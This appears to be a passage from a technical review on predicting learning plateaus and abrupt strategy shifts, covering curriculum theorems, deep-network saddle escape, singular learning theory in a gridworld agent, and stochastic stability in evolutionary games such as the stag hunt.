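Predicting the end of such a plateau requires each skill's success rate and the angle between the skills' gradients, which shows whether the skills interfere. Schaul and colleagues suggest checking for interference by training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. This is straightforward when the skills are known, but most tasks are not divided into skills. They offer interference only as a hypothesis for the plateaus seen in Atari games, and they note that many complex reinforcement learning runs have no visible plateaus.

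### Plateaus between difficulty levels

Learning one skill can also make another easier to learn, and the gap between easy and hard problems then determines how long the plateau lasts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this for training on right-or-wrong rewards. Each problem in the paper's setup consists of a starting state and a list of L moves. The model must apply the moves in order, and it earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. A frozen part of the network can already carry out any single move, so training only has to adjust the attention weights, which determine which move on the list the network uses at each step.

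Let Δ be the probability the model gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. The success rate on problems with L moves is about Δ^L, and the learning signal from them is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). If Δ is 0.9, the model solves 59% of five-move problems and under 1% of 45-move problems, and the signal from the longer ones is almost 70 times weaker. Because problems of all lengths share the same attention weights, training on short problems keeps raising Δ after their own reward has levelled off, though ever more slowly as 1 − Δ shrinks. The long problems show almost no reward until Δ is high enough for their own signal to take over.

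The theorem concerns a training set that contains equal shares of several lengths, each R times the one before. It measures the wait from 99% success at one length to 1% success at the next. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this wait is

(L_max/η) × d^(C − 1),

where L_max is the longest length, η is the step size, d is the number of states, and C is a constant that reflects how decisively the frozen part applies a move. The climb from 1% to 99% then takes at most about (L_max/η) times the new length. Since every length is smaller than d and C is large, the plateau is far longer than the climb.

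This result holds when R is large, which in the theorem means that R grows with d. If R stays fixed, the same power of d falls from C − 1 to at most CR/(C + R) − 1. With C = 10 and R = 3, for example, it falls from 9 to at most about 1.3. When R is fixed, the learner starts to get a useful signal from harder problems before it fully masters the easier ones, and it progresses smoothly from one length to the next.

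The theorem depends on several further assumptions:

- The order of the moves matters, and exactly one move leads from any given state to any other. (Technically, the moves form a non-abelian simple group.)
- A wrong sequence of moves almost never reaches the right final state by accident.
- The shortest problems have C moves, and the attention weights start out uniform.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps, and d grows without limit.

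Difficulty here also means nothing but length, whereas hard problems in practice may require knowledge that easy ones do not.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on a small model with 96 states, using moves whose order did not matter, contrary to the theorem's assumption. When they mixed lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the model progressed fairly quickly from one length to the next. When they used only 5 and 35, success at 35 stayed near zero. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers. With every length from three to nine digits in the mixture, the model learned them in order. With only three, six and nine digits, it was slow to progress beyond the easiest problems and never solved the nine-digit ones in 1,000 updates. These experiments support the claim that large gaps between lengths cause delays, but they do not test the predicted length of the delay, because the runs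 ended while the model was still on the plateau.

Measuring Δ during the plateau would help predict when the next length will become learnable. On five-move problems, success rates of 99% and 99.9% look identical on an ordinary plot, but they correspond to Δ of about 0.998 and 0.9998. The remaining errors on mastered problems therefore indicate progress towards harder ones. They can't be converted directly into a prediction, because a longer list spreads the model's attention more thinly and lowers Δ, so it would be better to read the attention weights. This is feasible in a one-layer model built for the purpose, but no one has identified an equivalent of Δ for a large language model that does multiplication.

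### Plateaus that come from the network itself

A network can also stay on a plateau when it sees the right answer every time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by two or more matrices of weights in turn. The relationship between inputs and correct outputs can be divided into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s that can be calculated from the data. With two matrices, the amount u that the network has learned of a mode is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so neither grows quickly while both are near zero. When the two start out equal, the result is

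τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. This is the same S-shaped growth as in the replicator equation. The time from u₀ to u is (τ/2s) log[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))], so stronger modes come first. From a start of one millionth, the network has learned half of a mode of strength 4 after 1.9τ and half of a mode of strength 1 after 6.9τ. In between, it sits near a saddle point. The error surface of these networks has no local minima that could trap it for good.

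Here the forecaster needs only the mode strengths and the size of the initial weights, both known before training starts. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also gave reasonable timings for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they cautioned that this probably depends on the problem. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples from which to calculate the strengths. Schaul and colleagues point out that the relevant states and rewards are not available at the start.

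Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extend this approach to a broad class of networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. They divide the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to matter. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. On a plateau, the active neurons have settled. Each dormant neuron turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error and slowly grows. Its utility is the average product of its output and that error, calculated as if the neuron had a size of 1.
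2. When one of the dormant neurons becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active ones. They adjust together, the error drops, and the new remaining error sets new utilities for the neurons that are still dormant.

A neuron becomes active when its utility, added up over time, reaches a threshold that depends on its initial size. If its output grows with the square of its weights, the threshold is the logarithm of 1 divided by that size. If its output grows with the cube, the threshold is 1 divided by that size, minus 1. For an initial size of 0.01, the thresholds are 4.6 and 99. Accumulated utility is thus a progress measure, a quantity that moves steadily during a plateau and reaches a known level at the transition.

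Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 20, which works like a clock face with 20 hours. They represented each number by a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will learn the strongest wave first, that each drop in the error will be proportional to the square of the wave's strength, and that the minimum wait for a wave will be inversely proportional to the cube of its strength. Halving the strength makes the drop a quarter as large and the minimum wait eight times longer, if the dormant neurons start at the same size. A numerical simulation of the two steps closely matched the real training curve. The researchers have proved that the approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink, but only for a particularly simple type of linear network, and there is still no general proof.

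A deep network can take much longer to leave its first plateau when more of its layers start with small weights. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) suppose that the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The escape time then grows with log(1/ε) if r = 2 and with 1/ε^(r − 2) if r is 3 or more. For ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 for r = 2, 100 for r = 3 and 10,000 for r = 4. For a given r, the total number of layers changes only the constants.

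The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the average correlation between the inputs and the target, which can be estimated from the training data. The law does not apply if that correlation is zero. Rawal and DeWeese show that in a network with a single output, all the features of the target start to grow together during this first escape, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs.

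## Does learning move through stages from simple to complex policies?

Most of the plateaus described so far end once a weak learning signal has had time to grow. Singular learning theory offers a different explanation, that a simple policy can be the better choice until the learner has seen enough data to justify a more complex one. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. If it also described gradient training, a forecaster could calculate when one policy would replace another from each policy's regret and complexity.

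### How the theory measures complexity

In this theory, a solution is complex if training has to set its parameters precisely. Suppose the regret near a solution is w², where w is the distance of a single parameter from its best value. The values of w that keep the regret below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the interval ten times shorter. If two parameters matter and the regret is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable values fill a disc of area πε, which becomes a hundred times smaller for the same change in ε. In general, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 in the first example and 1 in the second.

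Each parameter that matters in this simple way adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that has no effect adds nothing. Parameters can also make each other redundant. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a loss of a²b², where b has no effect as long as a is zero. Here λ is only 1/2, even with two parameters. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so λ is often well below half the number of parameters.

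### The critical amount of data

Elliott and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps a weight for every possible setting of the network's parameters instead of following a single policy. After n episodes, the weight of each setting is its initial weight times e^(−nG), where G is that setting's regret estimated from those episodes. The episodes may come from other policies, because the learner can correct for how much more or less likely each episode would have been under the policy it is evaluating.

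The total weight of a group of neighbouring settings depends on both their regret and their volume. Settings whose regret is more than about 1/n above the group's minimum lose most of their weight, and the remaining ones fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. The group's total weight is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ), where G is now the regret at the group's best point. Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the free energy,

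F = nG + λ log n.

The learner favours the group of policies with the lowest free energy, which is the sum of a penalty for regret and a penalty for complexity. The regret penalty grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the complexity penalty grows much more slowly, so with enough data the learner always favours the group with less regret.

Suppose a complex policy has less regret than a simple one by δG, and a higher learning coefficient by δλ. Their free energies are equal when nδG = δλ log n, which gives the critical amount of data n*:

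n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

For example, suppose δλ is 97.8, the difference Elliott and colleagues measured between two stages of their agent's training, and δG is an invented 0.05. The ratio δλ/δG is 1,956, so n* is about 19,300 episodes. The switch is abrupt, even though neither policy itself changes. At 19,200 episodes, the simple policy has about 96 times as much weight as the complex one, but at 19,400 the complex policy has about 83 times as much weight as the simple one.

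The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the initial weights. If those terms added a constant 100 to the complex policy's free energy, n* would rise to about 21,500. The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This is true if every action has a deterministic outcome and the network can represent an optimal policy. It generally isn't true in self-play, where the opponent acts partly at random and changes as it learns.

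### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the learning coefficient should rise at each drop. They tested both predictions on the cheese task described earlier, in which the agent is a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid of open cells. Reaching the cheese after T moves earns γ^(T − 1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more. The cheese can be anywhere in a fraction α of episodes and is always in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the team could calculate the regret exactly.

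The agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, began by moving at random and then typically went through three stages. The table shows the estimated learning coefficients from 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
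| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each fully relevant parameter adds 1/2, so the three stages are about as complex as solutions that fix 57, 252 and 657 parameters precisely. The order of the stages matters because stopping one run at around update 2,000, in the second stage, would have produced a mouse that went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

To estimate λ, the team started from a saved copy of the agent and repeatedly disturbed its parameters at random, while pulling them back towards low regret and their starting values. They then multiplied the average increase in regret by 1,000, so the three means correspond to average increases of 0.028, 0.126 and 0.329.

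These numbers seem to reflect more than the agent's performance, although performance could affect them because disturbing a better policy can do more damage. Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that λ was a linear function of regret (p = 0.0001), but a curved relationship could also produce that result. Better evidence comes from estimates that used only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third stages both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction at the transition, but it was much noisier.

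### Predicting the transition from the settings

The team also trained agents with 12 combinations of α (four values from 0.4 to 0.7) and γ (three values from 0.97 to 0.99), using 14 or 15 random seeds for each. The first stage always began early. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents always went directly from the first stage to the third. When γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7, only some runs skipped the second stage, so the settings alone did not determine which policy came next.

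Where the second stage did appear, a simple formula fits the number of updates that the transition from the first stage took:

updates = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

This gives about 990 updates for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The formula explains 99.3% of the variance, and its largest error is 9.1%. Both figures come from the runs used to fit the formula, and the team reports no test on new settings. The timing of the stages also depends on how close an agent must be to a policy to count as having reached it. A stricter cut-off lengthened the median gap between the first two stages by up to 43%.

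The fit is useful for planning another run of the same task, but it can't be used to detect an approaching shift during a run. It uses only α and γ, which the engineer knows before training starts, so its forecast stays the same whatever the agent does on the plateau. Fitting it also took well over a hundred runs, which an engineer starting a new task wouldn't have.

The formula for n* predicts these dates less well. Elliott and colleagues suggest counting every episode used in training towards n, to roughly compare the two kinds of learning. Each update used 9,600 episodes, so the 19,300 episodes in the example above would be about two updates. The real agent needed about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. For n* to be that large, the regret gap would have to be about 0.00017, which is far too small to produce the visible drop in the agent's regret.

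The effect of α is also the opposite of what the theory predicts. As Elliott and colleagues point out, a larger α gives the agent more reason to leave the first stage, because the cheese is in the corner less often. This larger δG should make n* smaller, but in the fit, each increase of 0.1 in α delays the transition by about 69 updates. The effect of γ does agree with the theory, since a smaller γ makes short paths more valuable and brings the transition forward. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the stages much better than their predicted timing.

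### Bayesian transitions and gradient transitions

The mismatch in timing is expected, because a Bayesian learner compares all parameter settings at once, while gradient training has to move from one to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied both kinds of learning in a small network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. The network represents each number by an arrow in a plane, and many of its solutions arrange the arrows in regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the numbers, while a hexagon represents all six. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon raises λ from 7 to 8.5, because it fixes three more parameters.

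The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it switched between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula describes Bayesian learning, even with a modest amount of data. But they never saw gradient training make the same switch. They suggest that the switch may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, and they state that a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in gradient training, for instance if a high barrier separates the two solutions.

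Gradient training did move between several other polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose each time. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: every transition in gradient training corresponds to one that a Bayesian learner would make between the same two solutions. Their analysis was consistent with this for all but two of the transition types they observed, and was inconclusive for those two.

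Even if the hypothesis is true, it is not enough to forecast a shift from n*. It concerns shifts that gradient training has already made, and it does not specify which of the possible Bayesian transitions an agent will go through. It also provides no way to convert an amount of data into a number of updates. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory can predict which solutions gradient descent selects.

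*Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes some progress towards an answer by deriving a long-run distribution for gradient training that equals the Bayesian one after an adjustment for how accessible each region is. This distribution describes where training eventually settles, but a forecaster needs to know when training will leave its current plateau. Many plateaus also occur near saddle points, as in ray interference, while the local learning coefficient is defined only at local minima. Researchers can still run the estimator at a saddle point, but they can't use the theorem to interpret the result.

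### Does complexity rise before a transition?

Even without a complete theory, an estimate of λ could be a useful warning signal if it started to rise while the score was flat. In the cheese task, it rose rapidly during the transitions themselves. Elliott and colleagues describe its value in the first stage as consistent, report no early rise, and did not measure a lead time. In the third stage, the estimate gradually fell while the policy barely changed. Frequent monitoring would also take a lot of compute, since each estimate took about five GPU-hours, compared with three for an entire training run.

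Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient λ in two small models that learned from fixed examples rather than rewards. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing. Most of these stages matched recognisable changes in what the models could do. The language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

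This method finds stages without prior knowledge of what the model will learn, which is an advantage over measures designed for one skill. However, the team located the boundaries on a smoothed curve of the whole run, and a pause in λ is hard to recognise until the curve starts moving again. The language model did begin to build the mechanism for continuing patterns one stage before its outputs changed. But Hoogland and colleagues found this by measuring how specific parts of the network passed information to each other, and they had already identified those parts from the finished mechanism.

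Complexity can also decrease during training. In the language model, λ fell during the third stage, from update 6,500 to 8,500. In the regression model it fell from update 40,000 to 320,000, while performance improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Under the free energy formula, a learner can simplify its solution without losing accuracy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these stages are not yet fully explained. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) similarly describes grokking as a move from a complex solution that memorises the examples to a simpler one that generalises. Someone watching only for a rise in λ could miss such a transition.

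Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy is related to the waiting time before a transition. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the change in free energy was related to the waiting time in the direction he expected, but it explained little of the variation. In a second test, with 60 networks of the type that Chen and colleagues studied, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions. Both tests used the free energy after the transition, which a forecaster would not have, and the first left out the 332 networks that never grokked.

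Lakkapragada suggests measuring the barrier between two solutions instead of only comparing the solutions themselves. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove how the barrier and the learning coefficient together determine the average wait when random noise drives a learner from one solution to another. If ε is the strength of the noise, h the height of the barrier and d the number of parameters, the average wait is proportional to

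ε^(λ − d/2) × e^(h/ε),

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. With ε = 0.01, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 holds the learner about 100 times longer, and raising the barrier by 0.05 lengthens the wait by a factor of about 150. Simple solutions are thus harder to leave, even when the alternative is just as good.

Wang and Zhu assume that both solutions are equally good and that the noise is the same in every direction. Neither assumption usually holds for strategy shifts in gradient training. Their formula also gives only the average wait, and individual waits vary widely around that average when the hazard rate is constant. But the mice that moved from the first stage to the second all did so within 9.1% of the fitted time, so a rare chance event is unlikely to have ended that plateau.

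## Which equilibrium does a population leave, and how long does it wait?

The mice left their first stage on schedule, but a learner can stay at an equilibrium that it will leave only by accident, as hare hunters do in the stag hunt. Game theorists have studied such accidents since about 1990. For simple games, they can calculate which equilibrium a population leaves more easily, how long it stays at an equilibrium on average, and what path it takes when it leaves.

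### Equilibria that survive constant mistakes

In evolutionary game theory, an equilibrium usually counts as stable if a small group that tries another strategy would die out. In the stag hunt, both stag and hare pass this test, so it does not distinguish between them. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that the test fails to capture long-run stability when random events keep disturbing the population. They added noise to the replicator equation and studied where the population would spend its time as the noise weakened. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the noise goes to zero.

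Two papers from 1993 applied the idea to finite populations whose members make individual mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), strategies spread according to their current success, but any player may also change strategy at random in any period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players see only part of the record of recent play, choose the best reply to what they saw, and occasionally err. In both models, when mistakes are rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium.

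In a two-strategy game where players do best by matching each other, that equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, whose strategy does better against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. In the stag hunt this is hare, even though the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff, because hare always earns 3 while stag averages only 2.5 against such a partner.

### Twenty hunters

To illustrate the calculation in a small population, suppose there are 20 hunters, and a hunter who goes after stag alone now earns 0 instead of 1, which moves the boundary between the two basins from 2/3 to 3/4. In each period, every hunter chooses the best reply to what the other 19 did in the previous period, but with a probability of 5% does the opposite. Stag is the best reply if at least 15 of the other 19 hunted stag.

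If everyone hunts stag, the population returns to stag after up to four simultaneous mistakes, because each remaining stag hunter still sees at least 15 others. After five mistakes, each of the 15 remaining stag hunters sees only 14 others and switches to hare. The five who made mistakes see 15 stag hunters and switch back to stag, so the next period has about five stag hunters and the one after that has almost none. The chance that at least five of 20 hunters make a mistake in the same period is 0.26%, so the population leaves stag after about 390 periods on average.

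If everyone hunts hare, a switch to stag requires 16 hunters to choose stag by mistake in the same period. If only 15 do, each of them sees just 14 other stag hunters and goes back to hare. The chance of 16 or more mistakes is about 6 in a billion billion, so the average wait is 1.6 × 10^17 periods. At one period per second, that is more than five billion years. Over the long run, this population would hunt stag for about two periods in every 10^15.

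| Hunters | Mistake rate | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 390 periods | 1.6 × 10^17 periods |
| 20 | 1% | 730,000 periods | 2 × 10^28 periods |
| 200 | 5% | 5 × 10^20 periods | about 10^150 periods |

When the mistake rate falls from 5% to 1%, the population takes about 1,900 times longer to leave stag and about 10^11 times longer to leave hare. It therefore spends a shrinking share of its time on stag as mistakes become rarer, and only hare is stochastically stable.

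### Resistance, radius and coradius

Most games have too many states for such a direct calculation, but counting mistakes is often enough. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) defines the resistance of a transition as the exponent R for which the transition's probability shrinks in proportion to ε^R, where ε is the probability of a mistake. When all mistakes are independent and equally likely, R is the number of mistakes the transition requires. The resistance is 5 from stag to hare and 16 from hare to stag.

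With more than two equilibria, a population can take several routes between them, and Young's method compares these routes. For each equilibrium, one draws a single arrow out of every other equilibrium so that following the arrows always leads to the chosen one, then adds up the arrows' resistances. The equilibrium's stochastic potential is the smallest total among all such drawings. The equilibrium with the lowest potential is stochastically stable.

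Suppose there are three equilibria, X, Y and Z. Moving from X to Y, from Y to X or from Y to Z takes three mistakes, and moving from Z to Y takes four. Jumping directly between X and Z takes eight in either direction. The drawing for Z with the fewest mistakes uses the arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, for a total of 6. The lowest totals for X and Y are both 7, so Z is stochastically stable.

This method identifies the stochastically stable equilibrium but not how long the population takes to reach it. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) addresses both questions with two measures, the radius and the coradius of an equilibrium. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of the equilibrium's basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that can bring the population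 to the equilibrium from the worst starting point, meaning the one that requires the most mistakes. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable and the average time to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. For hare in the 20-hunter game, the radius is 16 and the coradius is 5.

Z fails this test because its radius is 4 and its coradius is 6. But a population going from X to Z can stop at Y, so it does not need six mistakes at once. Ellison subtracts the radius of every equilibrium the population passes through on the way. Y has a radius of 3, which lowers the coradius of Z from 6 to 3, so Z passes. At a mistake rate of 5%, and ignoring constant factors, the wait is 20³ = 8,000 periods instead of 20⁶ = 64 million.

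Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that becomes a bat through two mutations. This happens much faster if a mouse with only the first mutation, a flap of skin, can survive. But the intermediate stage has to be fairly stable. If a single mistake were enough to send the population from Y back to X, it would usually go back before reaching Z, and the wait would rise to about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, periods.

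A forecaster who did not know about Y would overestimate the original wait by a factor of 8,000. This is a serious problem for predicting strategy shifts in complicated environments, where nobody has a list of the intermediate strategies. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, for example, reached box surfing only through several strategies that the researchers had not specified.

### The general law of escape

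The same law governs many systems that have nothing to do with games. In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers studied a particle that sits in a valley while heat jostles it at random. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell later extended the theory to systems in which no simple landscape of hills and valleys exists. When the noise is weak, the average escape time grows as

e^(h/T),

where h is the barrier's height and T the strength of the noise, as in Wang and Zhu's formula.

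Jaleel and Shamma apply the law to learning players, relating T to the mistake rate ε by ε = e^(−1/T). Then ε^(−R) equals e^(R/T), so the number of mistakes, R, corresponds to the barrier's height. A mistake rate of 5% gives T = 0.33, and a rate of 1% gives T = 0.22. In the 20-hunter game, reducing the noise T by about a third therefore made the wait 1,900 times longer.

A small error in the estimated barrier can cause a large error in the predicted waiting time. If the barrier is 20 times the noise and a forecaster overestimates it by 10%, the predicted wait will be too long by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

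Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018), in *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, compare a population at an equilibrium that is not stochastically stable to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. With very weak noise, such an equilibrium looks permanent. With intermediate noise, one should expect long plateaus near one equilibrium after another, with abrupt shifts between them, even though the game and the learning rule never change.

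The wait is close to memoryless, so the hazard rate is nearly constant. In the 20-hunter game, the wait is exactly memoryless for a population that starts out hunting stag, because every hunter revises in every period, so four mistakes today don't change what the hunters intend to do tomorrow. In systems that recover more slowly, the wait is still nearly memoryless if the noise is weak, because the system returns to the bottom of the valley many times before it escapes. A later section discusses what this means for warning signals.

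The route out is much easier to predict than the timing. When the 20 hunters abandon stag, exactly five mistakes cause the switch in 87% of cases, because six simultaneous mistakes are about eight times less likely than five. At a mistake rate of 1%, the share is 97%. More generally, as the noise gets weaker, nearly all escapes follow the path that requires the most likely combination of disturbances. Someone who knows the game and the learning rule may therefore be able to predict which strategy comes next, and through which intermediate states, even if they can't predict when.

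To find this path, Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, treats the population's states as towns on a map. A step with probability p is a road of length −log p, so the most probable path is the shortest route, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-planning method, can find. The calculation time grows with the square of the number of states. This is manageable for 20 hunters, who have 21 possible states if only the number hunting stag matters, but not for all the possible settings of a neural network's parameters.

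### A government that suddenly abandons inflation

A population can also shift abruptly when it has only one equilibrium. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, found this in a model of a government that learns about the economy from its own past policies. The government wants low inflation and low unemployment. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, but the public correctly predicts the inflation the government intends, so only random errors in controlling inflation surprise the public. The best policy would therefore be to aim for zero inflation.

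The government does not know this. It fits a straight line to past inflation and unemployment, with more weight on recent data, and chooses the level of inflation that looks best on that line. Suppose unemployment averages 5% and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. In a simple version of the model, a government that minimises the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment will aim for 5% inflation. It believes that cutting inflation by one point would raise unemployment by one point. The data support this belief because all the variation in inflation comes from the control errors, which do have that effect. Cho and colleagues call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the government is wrong only about policies it never tries.

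Occasionally, a run of unusual shocks flattens the fitted line. If the slope falls from one point of unemployment per point of inflation to half a point, the government will aim for 3% inflation. The public expects the cut, so unemployment remains at about 5%. The government now has data from two levels of inflation with the same average unemployment. This flattens the line further, so the government cuts inflation again.

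In the simulations, inflation stays near its high level for a long time, drops rapidly to zero and then slowly climbs back. It climbs back because, once it is near zero, it again varies only through control errors. As the older data lose weight, these errors make it look as if higher inflation would reduce unemployment.

Cho and colleagues describe the model with two sets of equations. The first gives the average movement of the government's beliefs, which always leads back to high inflation eventually. The second gives the path of an escape, calculated as the average movement under the most likely sequence of shocks that could cause one. The calculated paths matched the simulated escapes well. The average movement from the first set also points away from high inflation along much of the escape path, so an escape needs unusual shocks mainly at the start. After that, the government's own experiments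 move its beliefs further from high inflation.

This case is closer to reinforcement learning than the stag hunt is, because the learner's behaviour determines the data it learns from. It also shows that listing all the equilibria of a game is not enough to rule out a shift, since the government repeatedly moves to zero inflation, which is not an equilibrium of this model.

Similar jumps can occur without rare shocks. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* varies the government's prior beliefs about how its model should change over time. Under some of these beliefs, the high-inflation equilibrium is unstable and sharp cuts in inflation recur in a regular cycle. The timing of these cuts would be far easier to predict than that of random escapes. But the escapes lead towards low inflation under all the beliefs in the lecture, so the direction of the shift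 is safer to predict than its timing.

### When the learning rule changes the answer

The prediction that hunters will end up hunting hare depends on how they learn. Weidenholzer reports Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo's result that players who imitate the most successful player and meet partners at random settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff, which here is stag.

The example of the 20 hunters shows why. Suppose they split into ten random pairs each period, and everyone then copies whoever earned the most, again with a 5% chance of a mistake. If all of them hunt hare, two accidental stag hunters who are paired will earn 4 each, while everyone else earns at most 3. The whole population then copies them, on average after about 40 periods. Leaving stag now requires at least one mistake in every pair, because everyone will copy even a single pair that hunts stag successfully,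 so the average wait is about 13 billion periods. The game, the number of hunters and the mistake rate are the same as before, but the hunters now abandon hare quickly and keep hunting stag.

Which equilibrium survives also depends on how likely mistakes are in different situations. Weidenholzer illustrates an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman with an example in which 101 players need 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave it. If satisfied players at the other equilibrium make mistakes with probability ε² instead of ε, 40 of their mistakes are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, and the prediction switches to that equilibrium. Norman notes that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any equilibrium in which every player would lose by deviating can be the one that survives. He adds that several models with an economic reason for the mistakes, such as players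 making an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff, still select the risk-dominant equilibrium under certain conditions.

Adding a strategy that always earns less than the others can change the outcome. Weidenholzer illustrates this with a game in which strategy A earns 3 against itself and 2 against B, while B earns 4 against itself and 0 against A, which makes A risk-dominant. The added strategy, C, makes an opponent who plays A lose twice as much as one who plays B. Suppose 20 players all use A, and the losses are 200 and 100 points. If one player then uses C by mistake, B becomes the best reply for the other 19. They switch to B, and the last player follows. Going back from B to A through mistaken uses of A takes eight mistakes.

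A reinforcement learning agent may have many actions that it tries only while exploring. In the experiment by Hennes and colleagues described earlier, an action that always lost slowed an agent's response to a new opponent. The example with strategy C suggests that such actions can also affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

Jaleel and Shamma compare log-linear learning, in which a player weighs all available actions, with Metropolis learning, in which it compares its current action with one random alternative. For the class of games they study, both rules lead to the same long-run share of time in each state. But if a group of states holds the players for a long time under both rules, the barrier to leaving it is lower under Metropolis learning, even though that rule uses less information. Stochastic stability alone therefore gives little information about how long a particular plateau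 will last.

### Are the waits too long to matter?

A wait of 10^17 periods is too long to matter for any real population or training run. The 200-hunter population needs 5 × 10^20 periods to leave stag, and leaving hare takes even longer. Each additional hunter makes the wait to leave stag about 25% longer. Kandori and colleagues recognised this problem. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent accidents would hardly ever replace it with a better design. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do.

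Ellison also showed that the wait can be short if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the stag hunters stand in a circle, each plays only with the hunters on either side, and not everyone revises in every period. A hunter with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour earns an average of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so a single hare hunter can convert a neighbour if the neighbour revises first. Once two hare hunters stand side by side, neither has any reason to go back to stag, and the hunters next to them switch in turn until the whole circle hunts hare.

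One mistake can start this process, whether the circle has 20 hunters or 200. Reversing it takes mistakes by at least half of the hunters, because any two adjacent hare hunters can switch the rest of the circle back to hare. Weidenholzer points out that the number of mistakes needed to leave the risk-dominant equilibrium grows with the population, while the number needed to reach it does not. In a large population, this difference also makes the prediction robust to the objections about mistake rates and useless strategies. With three or more strategies, though, local and global interaction can lead to different equilibria.

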